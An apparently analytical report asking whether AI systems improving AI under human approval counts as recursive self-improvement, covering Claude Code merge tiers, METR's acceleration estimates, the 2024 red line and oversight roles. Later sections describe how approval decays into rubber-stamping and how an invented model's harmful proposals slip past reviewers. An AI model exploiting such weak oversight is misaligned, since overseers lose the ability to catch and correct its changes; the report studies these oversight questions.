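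Developers seem to have given up action approvals quickly. In a conversation on Willison's weblog, a Claude Code engineer named Thariq recalls reading permission prompts when Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025, and adds, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." That is one person's experience, but it's a reason to ask which of the two kinds of approval a company means when it refers to "human approval" of an agent's work.

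### Which of this code can improve a model

A figure such as "over 90% of code" combines code with very different effects on AI progress. Product code, such as code for billing, apps and websites, can earn money that pays for training, but it doesn't make a model more capable. If AI wrote all of a company's product code and none of its research code, the company would have a very high share of AI-written code but no meaningful self-improvement.

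Claude Code includes some product code, but it is mainly agent software, and improvements to agent software can quickly feed back into its own development. If Claude writes a better tool for searching a codebase, Anthropic's employees get it first, including the team that uses Claude to write Claude Code. Claude may then do the next task better without any new training. This fits the broad definition of self-improvement given at the start of this report, with people approving some of the changes but not others. It is less clear how far this loop can go, since the underlying model stays the same until Anthropic trains another.

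The team improves its AI reviewer in a similar way. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score on those cases. The standard therefore comes from real failures rather than the reviewer's own opinion, but it can't cover kinds of failure the team hasn't had yet.

Training code and experiments have the most direct effect on the next model, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. The starting code left a lot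 of room for improvement, and Anthropic cautions against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

Claude also works on real training jobs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of them, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

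These examples show that AI can make such changes, but not who approves them in ordinary work. The detailed public account of approval tiers covers Claude Code, whose repository is separate from Anthropic's main codebase. Training code is more likely to be in the main codebase, since Anthropic mentions that research jobs use code from it. In March 2026, people still made the approval decisions across the company. It is unclear whether this is still true for training code or whether the Claude Code team's tiers now apply to it.

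Another reason to treat training code differently is that some mistakes in it are hard to undo. The no-person tier is defensible partly because the Claude Code team can undo a bad change quickly. A slow kernel is just as easy to undo. But if someone merges a faulty filter for training data and the company notices only after weeks of training, reverting the filter won't remove what the model has already learned. The company would have to retrain from an earlier point or try to correct the model afterwards, so a check before the merge matters more for such a filter than for a change to a desktop app.

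## The case that human approval makes the process engineering

A person who stops a faulty data filter before it merges changes what the next model learns. On the first of the three views, this power to stop a change makes the whole process engineering. People rarely set the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A proposal improves nothing until somebody adopts it. A faster kernel that stays in a test folder leaves the next training run as slow as before.
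2. Where there is an approval gate, a person decides whether to adopt the proposal.
3. That person judges it by standards that people set, such as speed, correctness and cost.
4. Whoever decides which changes a system receives, by standards of their own, is the one who improves it.
5. So the person, or the organisation they work for, is the improver, and the AI system that wrote the proposal is a tool.

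The first three steps are mostly factual, and the facts vary between companies. Step 2 is false for the changes to Claude Code that merge without any person's approval, so a defender of the view has to point to the people who wrote the policy. Step 4 is a claim about what improving something consists of, so no company's records could confirm it. A defender can support it by appealing to people's control over selection, their responsibility for the result or their choice of goals, and a company can lose one of these while keeping the others.

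### Control over selection

A wheat breeder keeps seed from the best plants, and after enough seasons the wheat yields more. People say the breeder improved the wheat, although every useful mutation arose in the wheat itself. On the first view, a model's proposals are like those mutations, and the person who picks among them does the improving.

Compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run, are a closer precedent. A compiler often compiles its own source code, and the new copy may run faster than the old one. Hardly anyone calls this self-improvement, because people wrote the compiler's optimisations and chose to use them.

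Neither comparison fits AlphaEvolve well. The model writes its edits with the goal and earlier scores in its prompt, so unlike blind mutations, they already lean towards what the engineers want. And nobody at Google wrote the tiling rule that AlphaEvolve found. The automated evaluator also does most of the selecting that a breeder would do, because it rejects nearly all the candidates. How much choice remains for people depends on what reaches them. JetBrains' engineers tried five candidates in the full product and found that only two made a measurable difference, so they had a real selection to make. An engineer who receives one finished kernel with a passing score has much less choice.

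Heusser (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on a software consultancy's blog, argues that human selection is necessary because somebody has to look at a model's output and point out what is wrong with it. Without that, Heusser expects each generation to lose quality, like a photocopy of a photocopy. This worry is reasonable for text that only people can judge, but it doesn't apply to the training kernel, because a timer on a chip measures the code's speed accurately whoever or whatever wrote it. The post gives a reason to keep people involved wherever there is no reliable test, but the first view needs a broader claim.

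### Responsibility for the result

If a language model writes a bad kernel that ruins a training run, nobody can discipline the model. The engineer who accepted the kernel is accountable to the company, which is accountable to its customers.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, build a proposal on this idea. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and question the people behind it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it, even if it were the product of hundreds of agent runs.

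Responsibility may also affect how well people select changes. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence from 1996 that people who feel accountable for their decisions check more and defer less to automation. A named approver could therefore stop more bad changes than an anonymous one.

But people can be responsible for things they didn't produce. A publisher, for example, can be liable for a libel that a journalist wrote. Responsibility gives a company good reason to require human approval, but it does little to show that the person who approved a change, rather than the model that proposed it, improved the system.

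### Choice of goals

People chose every target in AlphaEvolve's first results at Google. An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* nearly isolates this contribution, because people did little else. Agents running on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

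Choosing goals gives people authority over the process, but to count as its engineers they would normally need to help work out how to reach those goals. For example, a city council that commissions a bridge chooses the goal, but nobody calls the council the bridge's engineer. A defender of the first view can correctly point out that there would have been no project without those human decisions, but the same is true of the council's decision to commission the bridge.

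Choosing what to evaluate may still be the hardest part to hand over. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into two problems, verification and choosing what deserves evaluation. Better evaluators could gradually take over verification. They can't settle what deserves evaluation, because an evaluator scores proposals against a criterion that somebody has already chosen.

### Who relies on the argument

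Batkovich nearly states the whole view in remarking that JetBrains' engineers own the benchmark, the review and the release decision. Anthropic's June 2026 essay may seem to endorse it too, because its definition of recursive self-improvement requires a system to work "fully autonomously", and Anthropic adds, "We are not there yet."

The essay supports less than that. Its definition describes the last of five stages. In the first, people write all the code. Chatbots, coding agents and today's autonomous agents follow, and in the last stage agents build and train models themselves. Anthropic does not describe the current stage as ordinary engineering, and the essay's subtitle refers to "progress toward recursive self-improvement". Anthropic thinks its evidence points to a future in which the gains compound even though people still set research directions and judge results.

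The essay's scenario of full recursive self-improvement also includes people, who mostly oversee, validate and verify the work of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these people could reject a successor AI system. If they could, then even the words "fully autonomously" in the definition would leave room for some human approval.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since used the term more loosely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he applied it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The word "full" makes these statements consistent with the June essay, since partial self-improvement can begin before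 full self-improvement does. But on the first view, a process with human approval isn't even partial self-improvement.

Other organisations also disagree. Some AI companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy, according to the Associated Press's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's automated "research intern" works under human direction, and that Elon Musk described people at xAI as "less and less in the loop", which treats human involvement as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by a feedback loop in which the improved version makes further improvements, a definition that doesn't mention approval. *CARE* applies the term to a customer-service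 agent whose error analysis and training run automatically, although new versions must pass evaluation and deployment gates before reaching production.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" is, but doesn't argue that human approval turns self-improvement into engineering. The essay focuses on what replaces human judgement inside the loop. Each automated signal stands in for a person on one task, and the improvement depends on the quality of that signal. Salvaggio doubts that a fully closed loop would keep working, because many copies of one model tend to converge on similar tasks, like the feedback when a microphone picks up its own speaker.

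As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. They didn't take feedback, and they carried on with approaches that had plainly failed. This supports the claim that people still contribute something agents lack, but it doesn't show that they contribute it when they approve changes, because recognising a dead end is a job for whoever is running the research.

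The question about the "self" is also a problem for step 5, which names the person "or the organisation" as the improver. Burtsev's boundary puts the organisation's models and researchers in the same system. An organisation that uses its models to build better models is then improving itself, and the approver is part of it. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to draw the boundary around the model alone and justify that choice.

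### Whether people still choose better

Anthropic has tested how Claude's judgement compares with that of its researchers. The company took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher sent the work off course for a while. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work before that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

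There were 129 such moments. The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the human choice in 51% of them. The best model of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, beat it in 64%.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had gone astray, so the results don't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If two golfers are equally good and you look only at the holes where the first one hit the ball into a lake, the second will win most of them. Anthropic acknowledges this, and as a check on the judge it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time there. This second set has the opposite bias, since it includes only moments where the researcher did well.

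The two results together give a rough idea of how the models would do on a fairer sample. Suppose that a share $q$ of researchers' decisions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second. The model would then win

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1 - q)$$

of the time, which reaches one half only when $q \approx 0.68$. Researchers would have to go astray in about two thirds of their decisions before the model matched them overall. If they went astray in 30%, the model would win about a third of the time. Real decisions don't fall into two neat groups, and the 20% covers the models in general while the 64% belongs to the best one, so these numbers are only illustrative.

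The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to estimate the outcome of the model's. This probably counted against the researcher in the first set and in the researcher's favour in the second, which would exaggerate both results. The 20% result still makes it unlikely that the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions. The selection can't easily explain the rise from 51% to 64% either, because both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic has released stronger models since April, so the researchers' advantage may be smaller now.

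The test concerned the next step in an investigation, so it is more relevant to how people choose a direction than to how they approve finished changes. It also shows that the first view is ambiguous about why people count as the improvers. The reason could be that they choose better than the models do, in which case the view will stop being true once the models catch up. Or it could be that the decision belongs to them, in which case how well they choose doesn't matter, and even a careless approver is an engineer.

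### When approval changes little

Suppose two companies run the same loop with the same model, tests and goals. The first puts every kernel that passes the tests straight into training. The second waits for an engineer to click "approve", and the engineer has never rejected one. Both companies have adopted the same changes and trained identical models. But if human approval makes the process engineering, the second company has been doing engineering while the first has been running a self-improving AI, which is an oddly large difference for a click to make.

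A defender can reply that the two companies have different processes even though their histories are the same. If tomorrow's kernel is subtly wrong, only the second company has an engineer who can stop it. This reply is good if the engineer has the time and information to notice the fault. But then the engineer's power to refuse matters, rather than the signature, and that power makes the process safer without changing who designed the kernel.

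A veto is also a strange basis for authorship, since a president who can veto a bill hasn't written it. But engineers don't need to be authors in this sense. The chief engineer of a bridge may not have drawn a single beam, but they set the loads, send drawings back with reasons and know how the parts fit together. Someone who does all this with a model's proposals is plausibly an engineer in the full sense. Someone who can only approve or reject proposals can keep changes out of the system but has much less say over what goes into it.

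The view is hardest to defend when the approver accepts every proposal. Such a record doesn't prove negligence, because the proposals may all have been good. The test is how the approver would respond to a bad one. If the approver would accept that too, people no longer control which changes are selected. A defender can still argue that the approver is responsible for the result and that people chose the goal, but those two arguments did the least to show who improved the system.

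This case is plausible. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. On the scale it used, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the person to understand the work. By the first view's standard, all of that AI-led work was engineering, whether or not the people who approved it understood it.

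### The 2024 red line

Human approval is also central to one of the red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which rules out any AI system that can replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement came from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held by Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

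The sentence is a rule about what to allow, not a definition of self-improvement. Under this rule, an AI system with approval and assistance can still be improving itself, just as people with tickets still enter where a sign reads "no entry without a ticket". The signatories' boundary seems to fall exactly where the first view puts its own, but it separates permitted from forbidden self-improvement, while the first view needs to separate self-improvement from something else.

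The heading above the sentence, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", gives the first view more support. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, likewise describes the concern as systems that can "autonomously" replicate or improve. A defender could argue that approved changes aren't autonomous, so the signatories never had them in mind. They may well not have been worried about approved changes, but that makes approved improvement a less dangerous kind of self-improvement rather than engineering.

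Other parts of the wording are stricter than a simple approval requirement. The rule requires "assistance" as well as approval, so a person who only signs off would not satisfy it. It also covers what a system is *able* to do. A system that could improve itself without permission would violate the rule even if it always asked first. The rule also applies to the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers a model whose work benefits only its successor.

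Bodkin and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, who took part in the Beijing meeting, apply the rule to AI-written code. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and argue that a company meets the standard only if its people understand the output and answer for it. The statement doesn't mention understanding, but this is a sensible reading of what approval was meant to achieve. The statement also isn't clear about whether people must approve each change, so a company whose engineers approve a merge policy once, and then let Claude merge thousands of changes under it, could claim to have given explicit approval.

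## The case that it is self-improvement even with human approval

If Claude merges thousands of changes under a policy that engineers approved once, a defender of the second view would call that self-improvement. They would say the same if an engineer had read every line. On this view, what matters about a change is whether it helps to produce the next one. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems propose changes that, once adopted, improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build.
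2. Some of these improvements raise the capacity to find more of them, because the next model proposes better changes or because researchers can run more experiments.
3. When that happens round after round, the process is recursive self-improvement.
4. A person who accepts some proposals and rejects others changes which improvements get through and how quickly. Those that get through still raise the capacity for the next round.
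5. So a process can be recursive self-improvement even if a person approves every change.

AlphaEvolve's training kernel satisfies step 1. Step 2 is an empirical claim that is hard to establish, because a new model may write better web pages than its predecessor without writing better kernels. Step 3 is a definition that, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't require full autonomy. Step 4 fails only in extreme cases, such as when an approver rejects every useful change.

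A simple calculation shows how much step 4 leaves open. Suppose that each unit of adopted improvement leads to $r$ further units in the next round. If $r$ is below 1, one initial unit grows to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.8$, the total is five units. Approvers who turn down a quarter of the further gains lower $r$ to 0.6 and the total to 2.5. With $r = 1.2$, each round would bring more than the last, without limit. The same approvers would cut $r$ to 0.9, and the total would level off at ten units. Both processes are still recursive with approval, but in the second, approval makes the difference between a large gain and an intelligence explosion. Approvers can also raise $r$ if they mostly reject changes that would have done harm.

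Calling a loop recursive is therefore a poor guide to how far it will go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 paper that allows recursion to run through people, agents and evaluators together, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI can assist research, that better AI can strengthen that assistance, and that the research can become autonomous enough to sustain the improvement. Evidence for the first, such as AlphaEvolve's results, doesn't establish the other two.

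The paper reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for systems that do much of the work with limited human direction, and even for these it requires a statement of "the degree and location of human involvement". That is a good rule for any loop with human approval, because "human approval" can describe both an engineer who tests a kernel and one who approved a merge policy months earlier.

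### What the "self" is

The argument also needs a "self" that improves. It could be one model, a line of models, or a laboratory together with its models.

A single model is a fixed set of numbers once its training ends. The Gemini model that wrote the faster kernel was no better afterwards, so if the "self" is a single model, the process isn't self-improvement, whether or not anyone approved the kernel. But by that definition, a model that trained its own successor without human help wouldn't be improving itself either, which is what most people mean by the term. The definition works better for agent software, because if the "self" includes Claude's prompts and tools, Claude can improve itself in an afternoon by changing them.

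If the self is a line of models, such as the successive versions of Gemini, the faster kernel counts as self-improvement because a later model in the line benefits from it. The approvers are outside that self, but that doesn't matter much. A patient who starts an exercise plan only after a doctor approves it is still improving their own fitness. The boundary of the self is less clear when companies learn from each other. If Claude finds a training method and Google uses it on Gemini, Claude has improved Gemini, but that would be self-improvement only if the whole industry counted as one self.

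If the self is the laboratory together with its models, as Burtsev draws the boundary, human approval can't count against self-improvement, because the people who approve the changes are part of the self. However, a laboratory also improves itself when its researchers write better tools for themselves, so Google and Anthropic were self-improving in this sense before their models wrote any code. The process is self-improvement on this definition, but we learn nothing about AI from calling it that until somebody measures how much of the improvement came from the models.

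The line of models suits the argument best because it makes the claim neither impossible nor trivial. It is also roughly what outside evaluators have tried to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on step 2 is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

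METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

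The scores of unreleased internal models don't fit the view that progress made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for this view from the public models alone.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says the estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

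The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress, and without AI the company would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If the new pace is 1.3, AI's share is 18%, and if it is 3, the share is 53%. Treating the causes as multiplying each other instead of adding makes little difference to the result. When the pace doubles, AI's factor is then $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$, close to the factor of about 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) credit to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

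Readers can't check the reasons for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence removed. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the models. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company.

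METR reports that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". People were still heavily involved, yet the pace seems to have doubled. If METR is right about the cause, AI can contribute a great deal while people still direct the process and approve much of the work.

The assessment can't show how human approval affected the work, because METR published no figures for individual stages of training and did not compare changes that needed a person's approval with changes that didn't. Approvers may have slowed the work, improved it or made no difference.

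Recursion requires AI's contribution to grow because of earlier gains, so a doubled pace also isn't recursion by itself. A very good new tool could double the pace once without raising it further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three stages, holding computing power fixed: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort yields better models. The $r$ in the calculation above combines all three.

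Davidson thinks METR's results show that the first stage is much stronger than expected, since a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in labour. On the second stage, the results rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speedup, but the shortage could still become a problem later. The third stage also looks a little stronger, because some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve rather than from extra effort. Davidson concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but is less sure that an intelligence explosion will follow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

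Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an indirect argument that AI's contribution must have grown. The reasoning is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI would have to contribute more and more to keep progress at twice its old pace. This is a good reason to take step 2 seriously, but the argument assumes that the doubled pace has lasted, and there is only about a year of data.

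### From faster coding to faster research

Coding is the easiest AI contribution to count, but research also involves choosing experiments, interpreting results and reviewing other people's work. In a note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) asks how much more research to expect from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the spring. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

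Let $C$ be the code a researcher produces and $N$ everything else they do. Kwa starts from a standard formula in economics for output that needs two inputs:

$$\text{research output} = C^{\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$.

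The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, which may be wrong. But Kwa finds that the answer stays close to 2.8 under other assumptions, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers who code faster will spend the time they save on that other work. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for the rest. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding. Coding then needs to be only about four times as fast, so they get less out of each hour, which roughly cancels the benefit of extra code being more useful.

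Kwa's result depends more on what the extra lines are worth. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If Anthropic's code has become that much wordier, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and the formula gives 2.1. Kwa quotes an objection from a colleague, Nate Rush, who suggests that the real increase could be nearer 2.5 times after also discounting code of very low value, in which case the formula gives 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times as much output per researcher.

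Overall progress increases less than researchers' productivity, because research also needs computing power. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, Kwa finds that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa's calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so people review code no faster than before. If they spend the same hours reviewing eight times as much code, each line gets an eighth of the attention, and the formula doesn't account for that loss. Some of the gain may therefore come from weakening the checks that make human approval worthwhile, unless automated reviewers make up for it.

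Cotra works backward from the doubled pace to the increase in labour needed to produce it. Training compute did not grow any faster, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration, and they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding them, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to allow for ideas already used up and arrives at roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

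The figures 10 and 2.8 are far apart, but they describe different times. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic reported over 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. Applying Kwa's formula to 45 gives about 6.7, although the two measures may not be exactly the same and many of the newest lines of code may have little value.

### Thresholds that measure speed

AI companies publish policies that set out which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI research, which took its current form in July. By Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when the increase plausibly results from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power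 or other inputs.

Neither condition depends on who approves the changes, so a company could meet both even if its engineers approved every line. Anthropic thus treats the process as a risk before it is fully autonomous, though it reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for processes that are.

METR (2026) had raised a related point in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Among other things, METR said, Anthropic's argument did not account for AI substantially accelerating AI research before it could fully automate it.

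In August, Anthropic published a risk report that put the speedup from AI at less than double. A confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

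METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That seems right, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, believes Anthropic has already met it.

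Other companies have also used speed as a measure. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" level for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level was fully automated AI research, and one of its two signs was that, for several months, a model generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI. None of these levels depended on who approved the changes.

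These thresholds show that three companies that define "self-improvement" very differently, or not at all, expected faster progress to be dangerous even with people still involved. The thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, so they can't establish what the term means.

### Computers that help design computers

Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. Faster chips run the design software faster, which helps engineers design the next chips. The five steps work just as well with "computers" in place of "AI systems", so by the same argument the whole chip industry has been improving itself since long before language models. The argument might also apply to the steel industry, whose machines are made of steel. If the label "self-improvement" fits all of these, applying it to AI isn't very informative.

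One reply is that AI now does a larger share of the work than chip-design software does. That software searches for good layouts within limits that engineers set, while people came up with most of the new designs and improved the software itself. Claude writes the changes and increasingly decides which experiments to run. The difference is real, but shares of work are hard to measure, as Anthropic's 26% estimate for August showed.

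Another reply is to ask what would happen without the AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a test like this, interpreting a fourfold speedup to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but did four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. The test is good for measuring how useful AI is, but it doesn't answer the objection, because by this test computers contribute more to designing chips than Claude does to designing its successors. Chip design would stop without computers, since nobody could lay out a modern chip with billions of transistors by hand. Anthropic would keep about 60% of its current pace without AI, on METR's central figures.

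A better test is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Better computers helped chip designers, but the industry still needed ever larger teams of engineers to keep up its pace, so the feedback was weak. At Anthropic, the pace of improvement seems to have doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR attributes most of the increase to the models. The $r$ in the earlier calculation was probably small for chips and is now considerably larger for AI.

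That is a difference of degree. No value of $r$ marks the point at which an industry starts to improve itself, and Anthropic's factor of two is a convenient round number. A defender can accept this and say that the chip industry was also improving itself, only weakly. I. J. Good's argument doesn't depend on a sharp line either. But anyone who takes this position should say how strong the feedback is whenever they call a process self-improving, and its strength in AI is still very uncertain. Even if the 80% is exact, METR's range for the overall pace implies that AI's share of current progress is anywhere from under a fifth to over a half.

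## The case that it depends on what the approver contributes

The first two views depend little on what the approver does. On the third view, an approval gate alone doesn't determine whether the process is engineering or self-improvement, because approval can be a real choice or a formality.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make this distinction precise. They write about AI systems in use, such as tools that advise judges on parole, but their definitions also work for code. A person is "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without them. A required sign-off meets this definition however routine it is, and Baum and Laux call it a gate. A switch is a person who can step in and change the course of a process that runs without them. To count as an overseer, a person must be prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene in ways that substantially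 reduce the risks from AI. Somebody who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but isn't an overseer, and an on-call engineer who can revert any change within minutes may do more good.

### Four roles and a substitution test

A person can contribute to an AI-proposed change in four ways:

- They can set the aim, by deciding that the kernel should get faster without changing its answers.
- They can choose among options, for example by preferring a simple kernel that is 20% faster to a baffling one that is 23% faster.
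- They can veto a change, which keeps it out of the system.
- They can take responsibility, which means answering for the result. The Claude Code team's slogan for this, in Wang's post, is "You land it, you own it."

Requiring a person's approval gives them a veto and usually some responsibility, but it doesn't show that they set the aim or had alternatives to choose from.

Replacing the approver with one who always says yes would show how much a veto matters. A similar test works for two of the other roles. A rule that takes the highest-scoring option can replace a person who chooses among options, and the model can pick its own target instead of having a person set the aim. Responsibility is harder to test, because it affects the outcome only if people check a change more carefully when they expect to answer for it.

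If a company replaces a careless approver with someone who always says yes, the same changes merge as before. The approver can still seem essential, because approval is a required step and nothing would merge if the company removed them without a replacement.

The comparison with an approver who always says yes has to run for a while, because reviewers also influence which changes reach them. An approver who gets every fault fixed before approving may never reject anything, but the always-yes approver would have let those faults through. If people stopped reading the changes, they would become less familiar with their own code, and the effects might take months to show.

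The test also needs some bad proposals. If all of a model's proposals have been good, the only way to tell whether the approver is checking them is to plant a fault in one.

### A thousand proposals

In this invented example, a model makes 1,000 proposals that pass the automated tests, and 50 of them are harmful in ways the tests miss. A careful reviewer rejects 30 of the harmful proposals and 38 good ones. A hurried reviewer rejects five harmful proposals and five good ones.

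| Approver | Adopted | Harmful ones adopted | Harmful share | Good ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Hurried | 990 | 45 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Careful | 932 | 20 | 2.1% | 38 |

The careful reviewer more than halves the harmful share, while the hurried one hardly changes it. Hurried review seems to be common. When Anthropic launched Code Review, it said customers had reported that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more general pattern in which case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows.

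The number of rejections is a poor measure of what a reviewer contributes. A reviewer who rejected 68 proposals at random, as many as the careful reviewer did, would stop only three or four harmful ones and leave the harmful share at about 5%. This reviewer changes what the company adopts without contributing any judgement, so a fair test compares the real approver with a random one as well as with one who always says yes. The share of rejections that were right is also misleading, because it ranks the hurried reviewer (50%) above the careful one (44%).

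Whether careful review is worth having depends on how bad the harmful changes are. Let a good change be worth 1 and a harmful one cost $h$. Compared with saying yes to everything, the careful reviewer avoids a loss of $30h$ and gives up 38, so the review pays off if

$$30h > 38, \qquad h > 1.27$$

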